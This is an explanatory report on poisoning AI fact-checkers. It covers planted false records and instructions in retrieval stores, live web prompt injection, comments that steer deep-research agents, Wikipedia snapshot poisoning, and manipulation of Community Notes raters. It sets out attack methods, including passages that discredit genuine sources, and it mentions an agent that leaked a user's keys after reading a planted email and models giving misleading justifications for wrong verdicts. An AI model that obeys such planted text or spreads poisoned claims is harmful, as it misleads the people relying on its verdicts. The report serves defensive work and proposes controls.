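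The attack's success also depended on the model's prior knowledge. Wu and colleagues sorted FEVER claims by comparing the model's verdict without evidence, its verdict with evidence, and the correct answer. The attack succeeded on 52% of claims where all three agreed, 75% where the model's two verdicts conflicted, and 98% where there was not enough information to reach a verdict. Together with the retrieval results, this suggests that new and obscure claims are the most exposed, because the planted record has few genuine records to outrank and the model has little prior knowledge to counter it.

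These tests have two important limits. The model saw only the text of each passage, whereas a real fact-checker may also see the publisher, the contributor's account and the date. In the hibiscus example, that information would have shown that the research note came from an account opened last month. The models are also old, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024. Newer models may resist better, but ADMIT gives no reason to expect that reasoning alone will solve the problem, because the reasoning models changed their verdicts about as often as the ordinary commercial ones.

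### Why planted instructions did worse

On GPT-4o, planted instructions succeeded on at most 18% of claims, and planting more of them didn't raise the success rate. Failed retrieval is an unlikely explanation, because Wu and colleagues put the target claim in front of each instruction so that the search would find it. More plausibly, a bare instruction fails because it offers no evidence against the genuine passages. Developers have also trained models to resist obvious commands in retrieved text, and several copies of the same command may trigger this resistance more than one does. With Llama 3.3 70B on FEVER, success fell from 39% with one instruction to 14% with five.

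Planted instructions still matter. Wu and colleagues used a simple instruction as a baseline and put their effort into improving the falsehoods. Chang and colleagues put more effort into their instruction attack, and a single retrieved document made most of the 11 open models they tested give the fixed answer on nearly every query. Instructions also worked on GPT-4o in a system of several cooperating agents, where one planted email got it to send out a user's private access keys in more than 80% of trials.

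The results therefore seem to depend heavily on the wording, the model and the task. Planted falsehoods look like a larger risk than planted instructions for a fact-checker built on a well-defended commercial model. With a small open model, a planted instruction may be just as effective if the search returns it, and it takes less work to write.

### Records that discredit other records

The CorruptRAG passages in the table assert the false answer and add that sources with the correct answer are out of date. They contain no instructions to the model, so under the definitions used here the attack is a planted falsehood, much like a hibiscus note claiming that the newspaper had withdrawn its fact-check. Wu and colleagues, however, group it with instruction attacks. With only one planted passage, CorruptRAG did slightly better than ADMIT against GPT-4o on three of the four datasets.

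Korn measured how much this wording adds by comparing two kinds of planted passage that gave the same false answer to the same question. One was the plainly written passage described earlier. The other began with the question, to help retrieval, and claimed that newer information had overturned the usual answer. On a simple system, the attack's success rate was 32.8% with the first kind and 83.0% with the second. Based on the questions for which the search returned both kinds, Korn attributes about 18 points of the increase to better retrieval and 32 points to the wording. An attacker may therefore gain more by undermining the legitimate sources than by improving the planted record's rank.

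ToxicRAG, a September 2026 study by Lu and colleagues, tests an attack that plants one passage per question. Each passage presents the established answer as formerly correct, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly agree. They tested the attack on three question-answering datasets with four small open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions and matched or beat the strongest earlier attack in every combination of model and dataset.

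However, the highest figures come from a test that was unusually easy for the attacker. For Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the store contained only 115 to 127 honest passages. Lu and colleagues added 100 planted ones, one for each question, so planted passages made up nearly half of the store. They also ran each test only once. Their results are good evidence that small models accept a well-told story about changed facts, but they don't show how often the attack would work in a large archive.

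These stories are hard to deal with because facts do change. Medical guidance gets revised, newspapers withdraw articles, and a fact-checker that ignored every notice of a revision or withdrawal would give outdated verdicts.

### Checkers that split a claim into questions

The fact-checkers in the ADMIT tests mostly searched once and judged once. More elaborate systems break the claim into smaller questions, search for each one, and combine the answers. He and colleagues call these systems agentic because the language model plans its own searches. They tested two of them, DEFAME and InFact, and a simple system that uses the whole claim as its search query. For each system, they used only the AVeriTeC claims it had judged correctly before the attack, which numbered between 265 and 274.

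Splitting a claim into smaller questions gives some protection against older attacks. He and colleagues give the example of a claim that the actor Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. PoisonedRAG would plant passages stating that Connery wrote the letter. An agentic checker might instead search for where the story first appeared, which those passages don't address. It would then be more likely to find unpoisoned evidence tracing the story to Scoopertino, a satirical website, and that evidence could decide the verdict even if the answers to other questions were wrong.

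The results fit this explanation. At the 8% poisoning rate, PoisonedRAG changed 57.4% of the simple system's verdicts, but only 42.4% of DEFAME's and 45.3% of InFact's.

Fact2Fiction removes much of this protection by splitting the claim as well. It predicts the questions the checker will probably ask, plans false answers that agree with one another, and plants records for each question. At the same 8% rate, it changed 63.6% of DEFAME's verdicts and 59.9% of InFact's. If changes to "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence" also count, DEFAME returned a wrong verdict on 74.7% of the claims and InFact on 77.0%.

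Retrieval and content both affected whether planted records changed a verdict. When He and colleagues stopped matching the records to the predicted searches, success on DEFAME at the 8% rate fell from 63.6% to 49.4%. At the 1% rate, planted text made up nearly the same share of what DEFAME retrieved under both attacks, about 65%. But Fact2Fiction, whose records contradicted the particular facts on which the verdict depended, still succeeded on 42.4% of claims, compared with 33.5% for the other attack.

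Covering many questions also makes the planted records less alike. He et al. tried a filter that removes retrieved passages suspiciously similar to one another. At the 1% rate on DEFAME, the filter cut PoisonedRAG's success to 10.0%, but Fact2Fiction still succeeded on 26.0% of claims.

The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the most successful attacks needed dozens of records on a single claim. It would be hard to get that many past a moderated archive, though much easier to spread them across the open web. The 1% results, with about eight records per claim, are more relevant to a shared knowledge base. In those tests, Fact2Fiction still changed more than 40% of verdicts on both agentic systems.

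### Comparing other designs

Korn's May 2026 study compares four ways of handling retrieved text, all using GPT-5-mini. The task was to answer 921 questions, each with one planted passage. The simple design searches once and answers. The agentic design can search again with different wording. In the debate design, separate copies of the model each read one passage and then argue about the answer. The recursive design collects all the passages, typically about 2,600, from the relevant Wikipedia articles and writes code to inspect and compare them.

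The attack columns below cover only questions that the design answered correctly without an attack and for which the planted passage reached the system.

| Design | Correct answers without an attack | Attack success: plain false passage | Attack success: passage discrediting other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
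| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Later models may not have solved the problem. GPT-5-mini is a newer reasoning model than those in the ADMIT tests, yet with the simple design, one well-written passage among ten misled it on 81.9% of questions. But it is a small model from 2025, and the newest known to have been attacked in any of these tests, so we can't infer from these figures how the strongest models of 2026 would respond.

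The design made a large difference. The agentic system handled plain falsehoods well, probably because further searches brought in more honest evidence, but it was much weaker against passages that discredited other sources. The recursive design did best, although Korn can't tell whether this was because of its method of comparison or because it had thousands of honest passages to compare with a single planted one. It was also slow, taking a median of 79.5 seconds per question, compared with 6.4 for the simple design and 11.0 for the agentic one.

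The debate design's figures are harder to interpret because it gave no definite answer on 41.4% of questions even with no planted passage, and Korn's version differed from the original in ways that may have weakened it. A fact-checker that often returns "not enough information" may make fewer confident mistakes, but it will also be less useful.

Korn's attacker tailored the planted text to the question but not to the system's design. In Fact2Fiction, a defence that worked against a general attack became much less effective once the attacker planned around it, so the recursive system's 24.4% may be too optimistic if the attacker knows how the system works. Korn's study is a single-author preprint that used a language model to grade the answers, though the grades agreed with human labels about 87% of the time.

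### Justifying the wrong verdict

When a planted record misleads the model, the model uses the same records to justify its wrong verdict, so the attacker gets a justification without doing anything extra. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the model also gave its verdict before its explanation, so it was explaining a decision it had already made.

One example concerned the claim that the rapper Jay-Z approved of *The Grey Album*, an unofficial remix of his work. After the attack, the reasoning model o1-mini refuted the claim. Its explanation mentioned some reports that he had approved, but dismissed them in favour of the planted passage. A reader might take this for careful weighing of the evidence because the explanation acknowledged the conflict.

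It is less clear how often the explanation reveals the attack. Wu and colleagues report that every successful attack came with a deceptive justification, meaning one that matched the new verdict and showed no sign of manipulation. But they also say that models sometimes gave the attacker's verdict while expressing doubt about the quality of the evidence, particularly on claims with a definite answer. The 100% figure therefore seems too high, or at least depends on a broad definition of "deceptive". These expressions of doubt could help an operator, but only if someone reads the explanation as well as the label.

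Korn found that wrong answers often repeated the attacker's argument. When the agentic system answered wrongly after reading a passage that discredited other sources, 63% of its answers contained at least one phrase typical of such passages, compared with 34% for the simple system. A person reading these answers would be told that older sources were out of date, which could also make them less likely to trust a correct source they found later.

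A fact-checker's justification can also help an attacker plan the attack. Fact2Fiction assumes that anyone can submit a claim to the fact-checker and read its reasoning. The attack uses that reasoning to identify the evidence behind the original verdict, write records that contradict it, and plant more records on the questions that mattered most. Concentrating records in this way helped most when the attacker could plant only a few. At the 1% rate on InFact, the attack succeeded 46.0% of the time, compared with 33.6% when it spread its records evenly. At the 8% rate the gap was only three points, presumably because the attacker then had enough records to cover every question.

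## How planted records differ from live web injection

In live web injection, the hostile text is on a page that the fact-checker fetches while it checks a claim. The model receives fetched pages and stored records in much the same form, as text in its prompt, so a falsehood or an instruction in either can mislead it. The main difference is that the operator of a store can decide what goes in, examine each record before use and delete it afterwards, while an operator who relies on the open web can only choose which pages to read.

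### When the attacker has to act

An attacker must plant a record before the fact-checker searches the knowledge base, but can do so months ahead. In *Prompt Injection 2.0*, a security company's classification of attacks, McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) list databases separately from web pages and note that hostile text in a database can stay dormant until the AI system processes it.

An attacker on the live web can wait until a claim is in the news, then edit a page that already appears in searches about it. A fact-checker that opens the page gets the new text immediately, but one that relies on the short extract in the search results gets it only after the search engine revisits the page.

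If the operator last updated a knowledge base before a claim began to spread, the knowledge base can't contain anything written in response to the claim, including honest reporting. It could still contain a record from an attacker who planned the claim in advance.

### What a survey found on real web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for instructions to AI systems on ordinary websites. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for about 4,000 telltale phrases, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Adding results from two search services for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

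The aims varied, and one injection could have several:

| Aim | Injections | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | An order to produce random or useless output |
| Protect data | 4,093 | A ban on reusing personal details or copyrighted text |
| Identify bots | 3,096 | A request to include a telltale word in the reply |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | A general order to do something else |
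| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | An order to praise a product or cite a page |
| Extract data | 13 | A request to reveal the system's hidden prompt |

Only the reputation group is close to what someone attacking a fact-checker would want, and a few sites account for much of it. The 542 injections with instructions to cite a particular source, for example, came from just two hosts. Much of the rest seems to come from site owners trying to stop AI programs from collecting their content. In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 80.6% of the injections, while comments and other user contributions accounted for 1.8%. The 1.8% figure may be too low, because the archive probably underrepresents social media.

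The injections rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different injections by asking 13 models to summarise pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). Small models reading plain text followed it most often, in 8% of trials.

The survey gives a lower limit for instructions on the web but no estimate for false evidence, because a phrase search can't find planted falsehoods.

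Hostile text on the web can last a long time. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained the injection at that time. Site operators had added most of these injections themselves, so no moderator was trying to remove them. How long a text survives seems to depend more on who can delete it, and whether they want to, than on whether it is in a knowledge base or on a website.

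### How far one edit can reach

A planted record can affect only the systems that search the knowledge base that holds it, whereas a web page can affect any system that finds it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured how far a single edit to such a page might reach. The Cornell Tech study examined deep-research agents, which break a question into many web searches and write a report with sources.

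The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents. Between 16.7% and 23.4% of the URLs the agents retrieved led to user-generated content, mostly on Reddit. The same pages also recurred across questions. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 of its product-comparison questions.

An attacker's new web page has to compete with the rest of the web for a place in the search results. The attacker can avoid this by adding a comment to a page that already ranks well. A knowledge base has a similar weakness if contributors can edit existing records or comment on them.

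For each agent and topic, Zhang and colleagues chose the user-generated page that came up most often and added about 13 words recommending a fictional product or service. Their test framework appended the words to the search result after the search engine returned it and before the agent read it, so the researchers posted nothing online.

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports mentioning the product, once retrieved | Reports mentioning the product, all runs |
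|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The study's best-known figure, 38% to 51%, is in the middle column. The abstract describes it as the share of reports that cited the planted text, but in the detailed results it is the share that mentioned the product after the page had been retrieved. The last column is a better measure of the whole attack, although it still applies only if the comment is online and the search engine has indexed it. Zhang and colleagues did not test how long such comments survive moderation.

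The test also made the planted words unusually prominent. A search extract is only about 25 words long, and a real search engine might have left the new comment out of it. But the attack also worked when the planted text was less prominent. In another test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, using up to three pages per topic. The planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved. When an agent retrieved an altered page, 30% to 53% of reports still mentioned the product.

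Getting a product into a list of recommendations is probably easier than overturning a verdict, since the agent doesn't have to reject any other evidence. Success still varied by topic. Once retrieved, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. The researchers suspect that the model, GPT-4o-mini, treated cryptocurrency with more scepticism. Stronger models may behave differently.

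After a draft of the study came out, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements reported that people were already trying this kind of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues then gave Co-STORM 460 questions based on posts from such forums, and 10% of the reports it produced mentioned a compound that doesn't exist. A fact-checker that handles health claims would probably search some of the same forums.

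### Inspection before use and withdrawal afterwards

A store operator can hold a submitted record in quarantine while software scans it and a person reads it. A fact-checker that fetches a page during a check usually has time only for an automated scan. Scanning also takes more computation on the live web. Zhang and colleagues estimated that having a language model screen every retrieved address would increase their agents' model calls by 33% to 61%. A store operator can screen each record once, when it arrives, instead of every time a search returns it.

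Some simple filters fail in both settings. The planted text in the Cornell test was more fluent than ordinary forum posts, so a filter that rejects clumsy writing would have removed genuine posts and kept the planted ones. Filters that look for suspicious phrases also flag harmless text. When Google scanned web pages for prompt injections, many early matches came from research papers and security articles on the subject. A moderator can review such matches before they enter a knowledge base, but a live filter has to drop the page or let it through.

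About 87% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to people viewing the page, for example because the text was in the page's code or matched the background colour. A human moderator who checked the page in a browser would miss these injections.

Converting a web page to plain text can remove the signs that something was hidden in it. The models followed 3.9% of injections in plain text, compared with 1.1% when they received the page's code. Some models failed on the longer code version, but the rate was also 1.1% for a shorter format that preserved the page's structure, where failures were uncommon. Operators who save web pages should look for hidden text before converting the pages to plain text.

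When staff find a planted record, they can delete it and look up which verdicts relied on it. They can stop their own system from reading a hostile web page, but they can't delete it, so other systems will continue to find it until the site's owner or moderators act.

An auditor who opens a live web page after a wrong verdict may not be able to confirm what it contained when the model retrieved it. Khodayari and colleagues warn that a site could show an injection only to particular AI agents and serve everyone else a clean page. Operators who use live evidence therefore need to save each page as the model received it.

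Deletion also depends on someone noticing the falsehood. Zhang and colleagues describe an editor on Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went undiscovered for over a decade. An operator's power to delete records does little against falsehoods this convincing unless someone checks the facts.

### How much the model and the reader trust the source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, and varied the supposed source of each fact. All the models preferred facts with a named source to facts without one. They generally gave the most weight to government bodies, then newspapers, then individuals and social-media accounts. Repeating a fact from a less credible source could reverse these preferences.

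These were multiple-choice tests about fictional things, so the models had no prior knowledge of them. But they suggest how a store could make planted text more persuasive. A comment fetched from Reddit comes with a Reddit address, which may lead the model to discount it. If an operator saves the same comment under the label "verified archive", the model may treat it as coming from an institution. The model could also give a falsehood more weight if different accounts submit copies of it.

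In one Cornell example, the agent recommended a fictional restaurant and cited the Reddit thread, so a careful reader could see that the advice came from a forum. A citation to the fact-checker's own archive would not show that a user had supplied the record unless it also named the contributor.

### Controls for stored and live evidence

| Risk | Stored records | Live web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text gets in | Restrict who can write, and hold new records in quarantine | Restrict which sites the system reads, and screen pages automatically |
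| The attacker reacts to a claim in the news | Review new records on that claim more strictly | Prefer versions of a page from before the claim spread |
| One item affects many verdicts | Log which verdicts used each record | Log each page and save the text that the model received |
| The text stays in use after discovery | Delete the record and recheck the verdicts | Block the page, recheck the verdicts and report it to the site |
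| The source looks more reliable than it is | Name the contributor as well as the archive | Name the site, and separate comments from the main article |

The least selective way to protect live evidence is to block user-generated sites entirely. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight large platforms for Co-STORM, the average number of web addresses retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the average quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They conclude that blocking harms the reports, although the measured loss was very small. They also caution that their scores mostly reflect how well the model writes and may miss the value of first-hand accounts.

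Blocking platforms looks like a worthwhile tradeoff for many factual claims, but it would work badly for claims about what someone posted online, because the post itself is the evidence. A list of blocked platforms also doesn't cover smaller forums or hacked websites.

### Wikis, saved pages and scheduled copies

Some evidence falls between planted records and live web content. A Wikipedia article that the fact-checker fetches live is open to last-minute edits, like many other web pages, but volunteers may remove a bad edit without the operator's help. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied 18 months of edits to English Wikipedia. Their estimates imply that about half of the edits that volunteers reverted were gone within five minutes, and 90% within a day.

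Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles. A fact-checker can read the version from a day ago, then check whether editors have since removed any of the text it would use. This would avoid most short-lived vandalism, but it wouldn't catch a falsehood that no editor had noticed, and it would miss the day's news.

A web page saved into a store should go through the same approval as any other record. If the store keeps only the address, the page can change after approval. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for attacks that exploit this weakness. In their main example, large image datasets listed addresses on expired domains, so anyone could buy the domains and replace the images. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets.

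One defence is to store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, and reject content that no longer matches it. But harmless changes also alter the hash. Of 2.9 million images still online from one older dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. It is simpler for a fact-checker to save and use the approved text, with a date after which someone must review it.

In 2022, English Wikipedia made downloadable copies of its full text twice a month. Each copy took nearly a day to complete and went through the articles in a predictable order, so someone could make a false edit to an article shortly before it was copied. Volunteers might revert the edit on the live page within the hour, but it would remain in that copy permanently.

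Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could get into 6.5% of English articles, and between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles in other languages. They based this on public edit records and made no edits themselves. They acknowledge that account bans and editing limits would probably keep anyone from reaching these percentages. Those obstacles matter less to someone attacking a fact-checker, who may need to change only one article and can try again with the next copy.

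Carlini and colleagues studied data for training models, so applying their findings to fact-checking is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because a fact-checking store built from the same copy of Wikipedia would contain the same false edit. The edit might do more damage there, since the model would use it directly as evidence, whereas in training it would be one example among billions. To reduce the risk, the operator can wait at least a day after the copy is complete, compare it with the live articles, and drop any text that editors have removed. Carlini and colleagues proposed a similar delay for Wikipedia itself.

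### Choosing between stored and live evidence

The choice depends mainly on whether the answer could have changed since the operator last updated the store. A workable rule has three steps:

1. If the answer is unlikely to have changed, use stored records that someone other than the contributor has reviewed.
2. If it may have changed, use live evidence, starting with the organisation responsible for the fact and then news organisations that did their own reporting.
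3. If the only evidence is in unreviewed records or on pages that anyone can edit, return "not enough information".

The claim that hibiscus tea can replace blood-pressure tablets belongs under the first step, because doctors have advised on blood pressure for decades and the archive already contains a professional fact-check. A claim that a minister resigned this morning belongs under the second. A rumour that appeared yesterday and exists only in forum posts belongs under the third, no matter how many posts repeat it.

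Live evidence is safer on subjects that official bodies cover well. In the Cornell study, almost no user-generated page came up repeatedly for questions about weight-loss supplements, so an attacker would have had few useful pages to edit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that websites run by health authorities and similar sources dominated the results.

When a stored record reports a recent change, the system should check it against the live web, even if the subject is old. For example, if an archived note claims that a newspaper has withdrawn its fact-check on hibiscus tea, the system should check the newspaper's website before giving the note any weight.

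## Deciding who may write and what gets in

To keep out a bad record, an operator has to reject it before the fact-checker can retrieve it. If a volunteer's note enters the hibiscus archive as soon as they submit it, the fact-checker may already have used it in any of the overnight verdicts by the time a moderator rejects it the next morning.

### Five decisions about access

Operators should start by letting contributors' accounts submit text but allowing only reviewers' accounts to move it into the store that the fact-checker searches. This rule has to cover edits to approved records, imports from partner organisations and any verdicts that the fact-checker saves for later use.

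A record stays in quarantine until a reviewer approves it. The safest quarantine is a separate database that the search program has no permission to read. Marking records as "pending" in the main store is easier, but it fails as soon as a programmer forgets to exclude pending records from a query.

A waiting period does little by itself. Volunteers remove most bad Wikipedia edits within a day because many people see the live article. Only reviewers see a quarantined record, so if none of them looks at it, waiting a week achieves nothing. A record should leave quarantine only when a reviewer approves it. Reviewers also need time to check facts, which for the false hibiscus note would mean looking for the trial in a public register or asking the hospital.

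The next step is to limit how much people can submit. An attacker can avoid a cap on each account by opening more accounts, so the operator also needs to track submissions by topic. Twenty accounts could submit the 66 records of the larger Fact2Fiction attack, three or four each, without looking unusual, but the total would stand out on a topic that normally gets two records a month. Honest contributions also arrive in bursts, usually when a subject is in the news, so exceeding a topic limit should trigger closer review, not automatic rejection. Automatic rejection would also let an attacker shut out honest contributors by using up the limit.

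Some changes deserve a second reviewer, including changes to a published verdict, deletions, edits to records on medicine or elections, and any notice that a source has withdrawn or corrected something. Withdrawal notices are on this list because they can look routine, and in Korn's tests a passage that called other sources outdated was far more effective than a plain falsehood.

Finally, unreviewed contributions can go into a separate index. Staff can search it for leads, such as a link to a hospital's statement, while the program that reaches verdicts cannot access it. This lets staff use some of the information that quarantine would otherwise delay.

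The likely costs differ:

| Control | Delay | Labour | Honest contributions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate suggesting from publishing | Even a spelling correction waits | Someone has to approve every change | People who expect to see their work at once may leave |
| Quarantine | From minutes to weeks, depending on the queue | High, because reviewers have to check facts | Some evidence arrives after the claim has stopped spreading |
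| Limits by account and topic | Mostly affects prolific contributors and busy topics | Low, apart from appeals | Experts with new accounts, and volunteers who exceed the cap |
| Second review of sensitive changes | Longest for the most consequential records | Roughly double for those records | Urgent corrections may get stuck |
| Separate index for unreviewed records | None for staff looking for leads | Upkeep of two indexes | Few, though the records can't yet support a verdict |

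The delay to urgent corrections is the hardest of these to accept, because a wrong verdict keeps misleading people while its correction waits. An operator could suspend any record that someone disputes, but then an attacker could remove good evidence just by disputing it. As a reasonable compromise, a reviewer could look quickly at the disputed record before suspending it and do the full check afterwards.

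### Two sums about gates and filters

As noted earlier, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts at a gate that passes 10% of bad submissions has an 88% chance of getting at least one in. For *n* attempts, the chance is:

P(at least one gets in) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

If a gate passes 10% of malicious entries, limiting the attacker to five attempts reduces the chance that at least one gets through to 41%. A gate that passed only 1% would reduce that chance to 18% even with 20 attempts. Two reviewers who each pass 10% would together pass 1% if both had to approve an entry and their mistakes were unrelated, but reviewers who use the same checklist tend to miss the same things.

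Explaining rejections makes this tradeoff harder. Honest contributors need to know what to fix, but an attacker can use the same explanation to improve the next attempt.

The other sum concerns automatic filters. Suppose 10 of 10,000 submissions are bad, and a filter catches 90% of bad ones while wrongly flagging 0.5% of honest ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9 | 1 | 10 |
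| Honest | About 50 | About 9,940 | 9,990 |
| Total | About 59 | About 9,941 | 10,000 |

Only about 15% of the flagged submissions are bad. If the filter rejected them all automatically, the archive would lose 50 honest contributions to stop nine bad ones. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each flagged submission would need about ten hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours to review everything. Reviewing only the flagged submissions would still let in the tenth bad record unless someone caught it another way.

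In a test where half the submissions were bad, more than 99% of the same filter's flags would be correct, even though its error rates hadn't changed. An operator considering a filter should therefore ask how common bad items were in the test. They should also ask what kind of bad items it contained, because a filter that catches 90% of planted instructions may catch few planted falsehoods.

### How Community Notes admits and limits AI writers

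X has published its rules for AI writers in unusual detail, and its own Community Writer must also follow them. As Miller and colleagues explain, each writer needs an X account with a verified email address and phone number. The writer then submits practice notes, and the system checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have links that load, and an automatic classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse.

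The remaining check uses ClaimOpinion, a model that predicts whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. The system compares the writer's scores with those of notes that raters have found helpful. At least 30% of the writer's notes must score above that group's 20th percentile, and no more than 30% may score below its 5th percentile.

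These are modest requirements. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 13 never submitted 50 notes. Of the other 52, only five failed, all on the ClaimOpinion check, and 47 passed, although 15 of those never went on to publish anything. The check may still discourage careless developers from applying, but a competent attacker could probably pass it, especially because anyone can use the same interface to score a draft before submitting it.

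After admission, a daily quota limits each writer. It depends mainly on the writer's hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − unhelpful) / (helpful + unhelpful + unresolved)

A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with a rate of 20% can submit 500, the maximum. For example, a writer with 22 helpful notes, two unhelpful ones and 76 unresolved ones has a hit rate of 20%, so it could submit the maximum even though raters had approved fewer than a quarter of its recent notes.

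That standard is still demanding. Among human-written notes with enough ratings to judge, about 10.4% are rated helpful and 9.0% unhelpful. An AI writer with the same record would have a hit rate of about 1.4% and get roughly the minimum quota of five notes a day.

The system also limits how many notes a writer can submit each day. A new writer can submit ten a day until it has written 20. If raters find three of a writer's last five settled notes unhelpful, its limit falls to five a day, and if they find eight of the last ten unhelpful, it falls to two. To prevent sudden increases in output, the limit is also capped at five times the writer's recent daily average, or at five notes if that is higher.

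Quotas work well against someone who mass-produces poor notes. They offer less protection against a patient attacker, who could build a good record on easy subjects and then submit one false note on the subject that matters. That note would use only one place in the quota, and a single rejection wouldn't trigger the restrictions.

### How raters approve a note

Raters make the final decision. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set out the basic method. Each rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful or 0 for not helpful. The algorithm tries to explain the rating that a person *u* gives a note *n* as a sum of four parts:

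predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is how generous raters are in general, *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is, and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ, so it is positive when the two agree and negative when they conflict. The algorithm estimates all these values from the ratings. Under the basic rule, it publishes a note if *i*ₙ is above 0.4 and *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

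Suppose *μ* is 0.17, and two raters of average generosity have viewpoints of +1 and −1. A note with a helpfulness of 0.5 and no slant gets a predicted rating of 0.67 from both, and the algorithm publishes it. A note with a helpfulness of 0.3 and a slant of 0.45 gets 0.92 from the first rater and 0.02 from the second. The algorithm rejects this note because it attributes much of the first rater's high rating to a shared viewpoint.

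Requiring agreement between opponents is a good defence against a group that promotes its own side's notes. But such agreement is only indirect evidence that a note is true, because people who disagree about politics can still believe the same false story about a medicine or share a prejudice. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warns that notes which marginalise a minority could win agreement among majority groups and get published.

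The rater gate is also slow, and few notes pass it. Truong and colleagues cite an analysis of X's notes up to January 2025, in which only 8.3% of submitted notes reached helpful status, after an average delay of 26 hours. Much of the problem is a shortage of ratings. A note effectively needs about ten to reach helpful status, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of unresolved notes had fewer. A single writer submitting its full quota of 500 notes a day would need about 5,000 ratings a day for all of them to have a chance.

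None of these gates requires anyone to confirm a note's facts:

| Gate | What it measures | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Link check | Whether the address loads | Whether the page supports the note or is reliable |
| Abuse check | Hostile wording | Polite falsehoods |
| ClaimOpinion | Resemblance to notes that people found helpful | Whether the evidence is real |
| Quota | Recent success with raters | The accuracy of any particular note |
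| Raters | Approval across opposing viewpoints | Errors that both sides accept, unless a rater investigates |

The gates also apply to finished notes, not to the posts and suggested sources that the Community Writer reads.

An operator who uses Community Notes as a source of records needs to separate the notes that raters approved from the rest, because X's public data includes both. At an approval rate of 8.3%, unapproved notes would make up more than nine-tenths of the store. They belong in the separate index for unreviewed material.

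### The Oversight Board's warning and its 5% to 20% figure

Meta adopted a similar system in the United States in 2025, using X's open-source algorithm. It then asked its Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that reviews the company's content policies, which countries to leave out of an expansion abroad. In its March 2026 opinion, the Board warned that community notes could become "a vector for manipulation" where someone can coordinate large numbers of accounts. It expected AI to make coordinated networks easier to create and run. It recommended that Meta leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks until data showed that its protections worked.

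According to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match for AI disinformation*, Meta told the Board that it had found no coordinated manipulation of the programme so far. Meta also said it would not allow AI note writers, and that contributors may use AI to help write notes but a human must submit each one. The Board had received only summary figures and couldn't tell from them whether Meta's safeguards were adequate, so its warning is a judgement about risk, not a finding that manipulation had occurred.

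In its account of the opinion, The Decoder also reports that if 5% to 20% of raters act in bad faith, they can suppress the notes they target. The wording matches the abstract of the simulation study by Truong and colleagues, who ran X's published algorithm on invented ratings. Each dataset had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, and the researchers matched the number of ratings per note and the mix of ratings to X's real data.

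In the main test, a group of bad raters targeted helpful notes from one viewpoint. They rated everything else honestly, but on the targeted notes they swapped "helpful" and "not helpful". When the group made up about 20% of all raters, the algorithm published none of the targeted notes. Notes from the other viewpoint were almost unaffected.

The lower figure comes from a different test, which measured what share of raters had to be bad to suppress 90% of the targeted notes. The share ranged from 5% in the worst conditions tested to 19% in the best, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they mostly rated notes from their own side or the other.

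Bad raters who didn't coordinate did more general damage. When about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note, the algorithm published none of them. X filters out raters whose ratings match the final decision less than two-thirds of the time. This filter removed most bad raters while they were few, but it stopped working once there were enough of them to change the decisions, because their ratings then matched.

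These results don't show how many accounts an attacker would need on X. Suppressing a whole viewpoint's notes might take nearly 58,000, which is 5% of the roughly 1.15 million raters in the study's real dataset. An attacker targeting one note may need only a fifth of its ratings, which could be two people out of ten. A small group that rated honestly elsewhere would probably get past the filter, but this is a guess because the simulation didn't test it.

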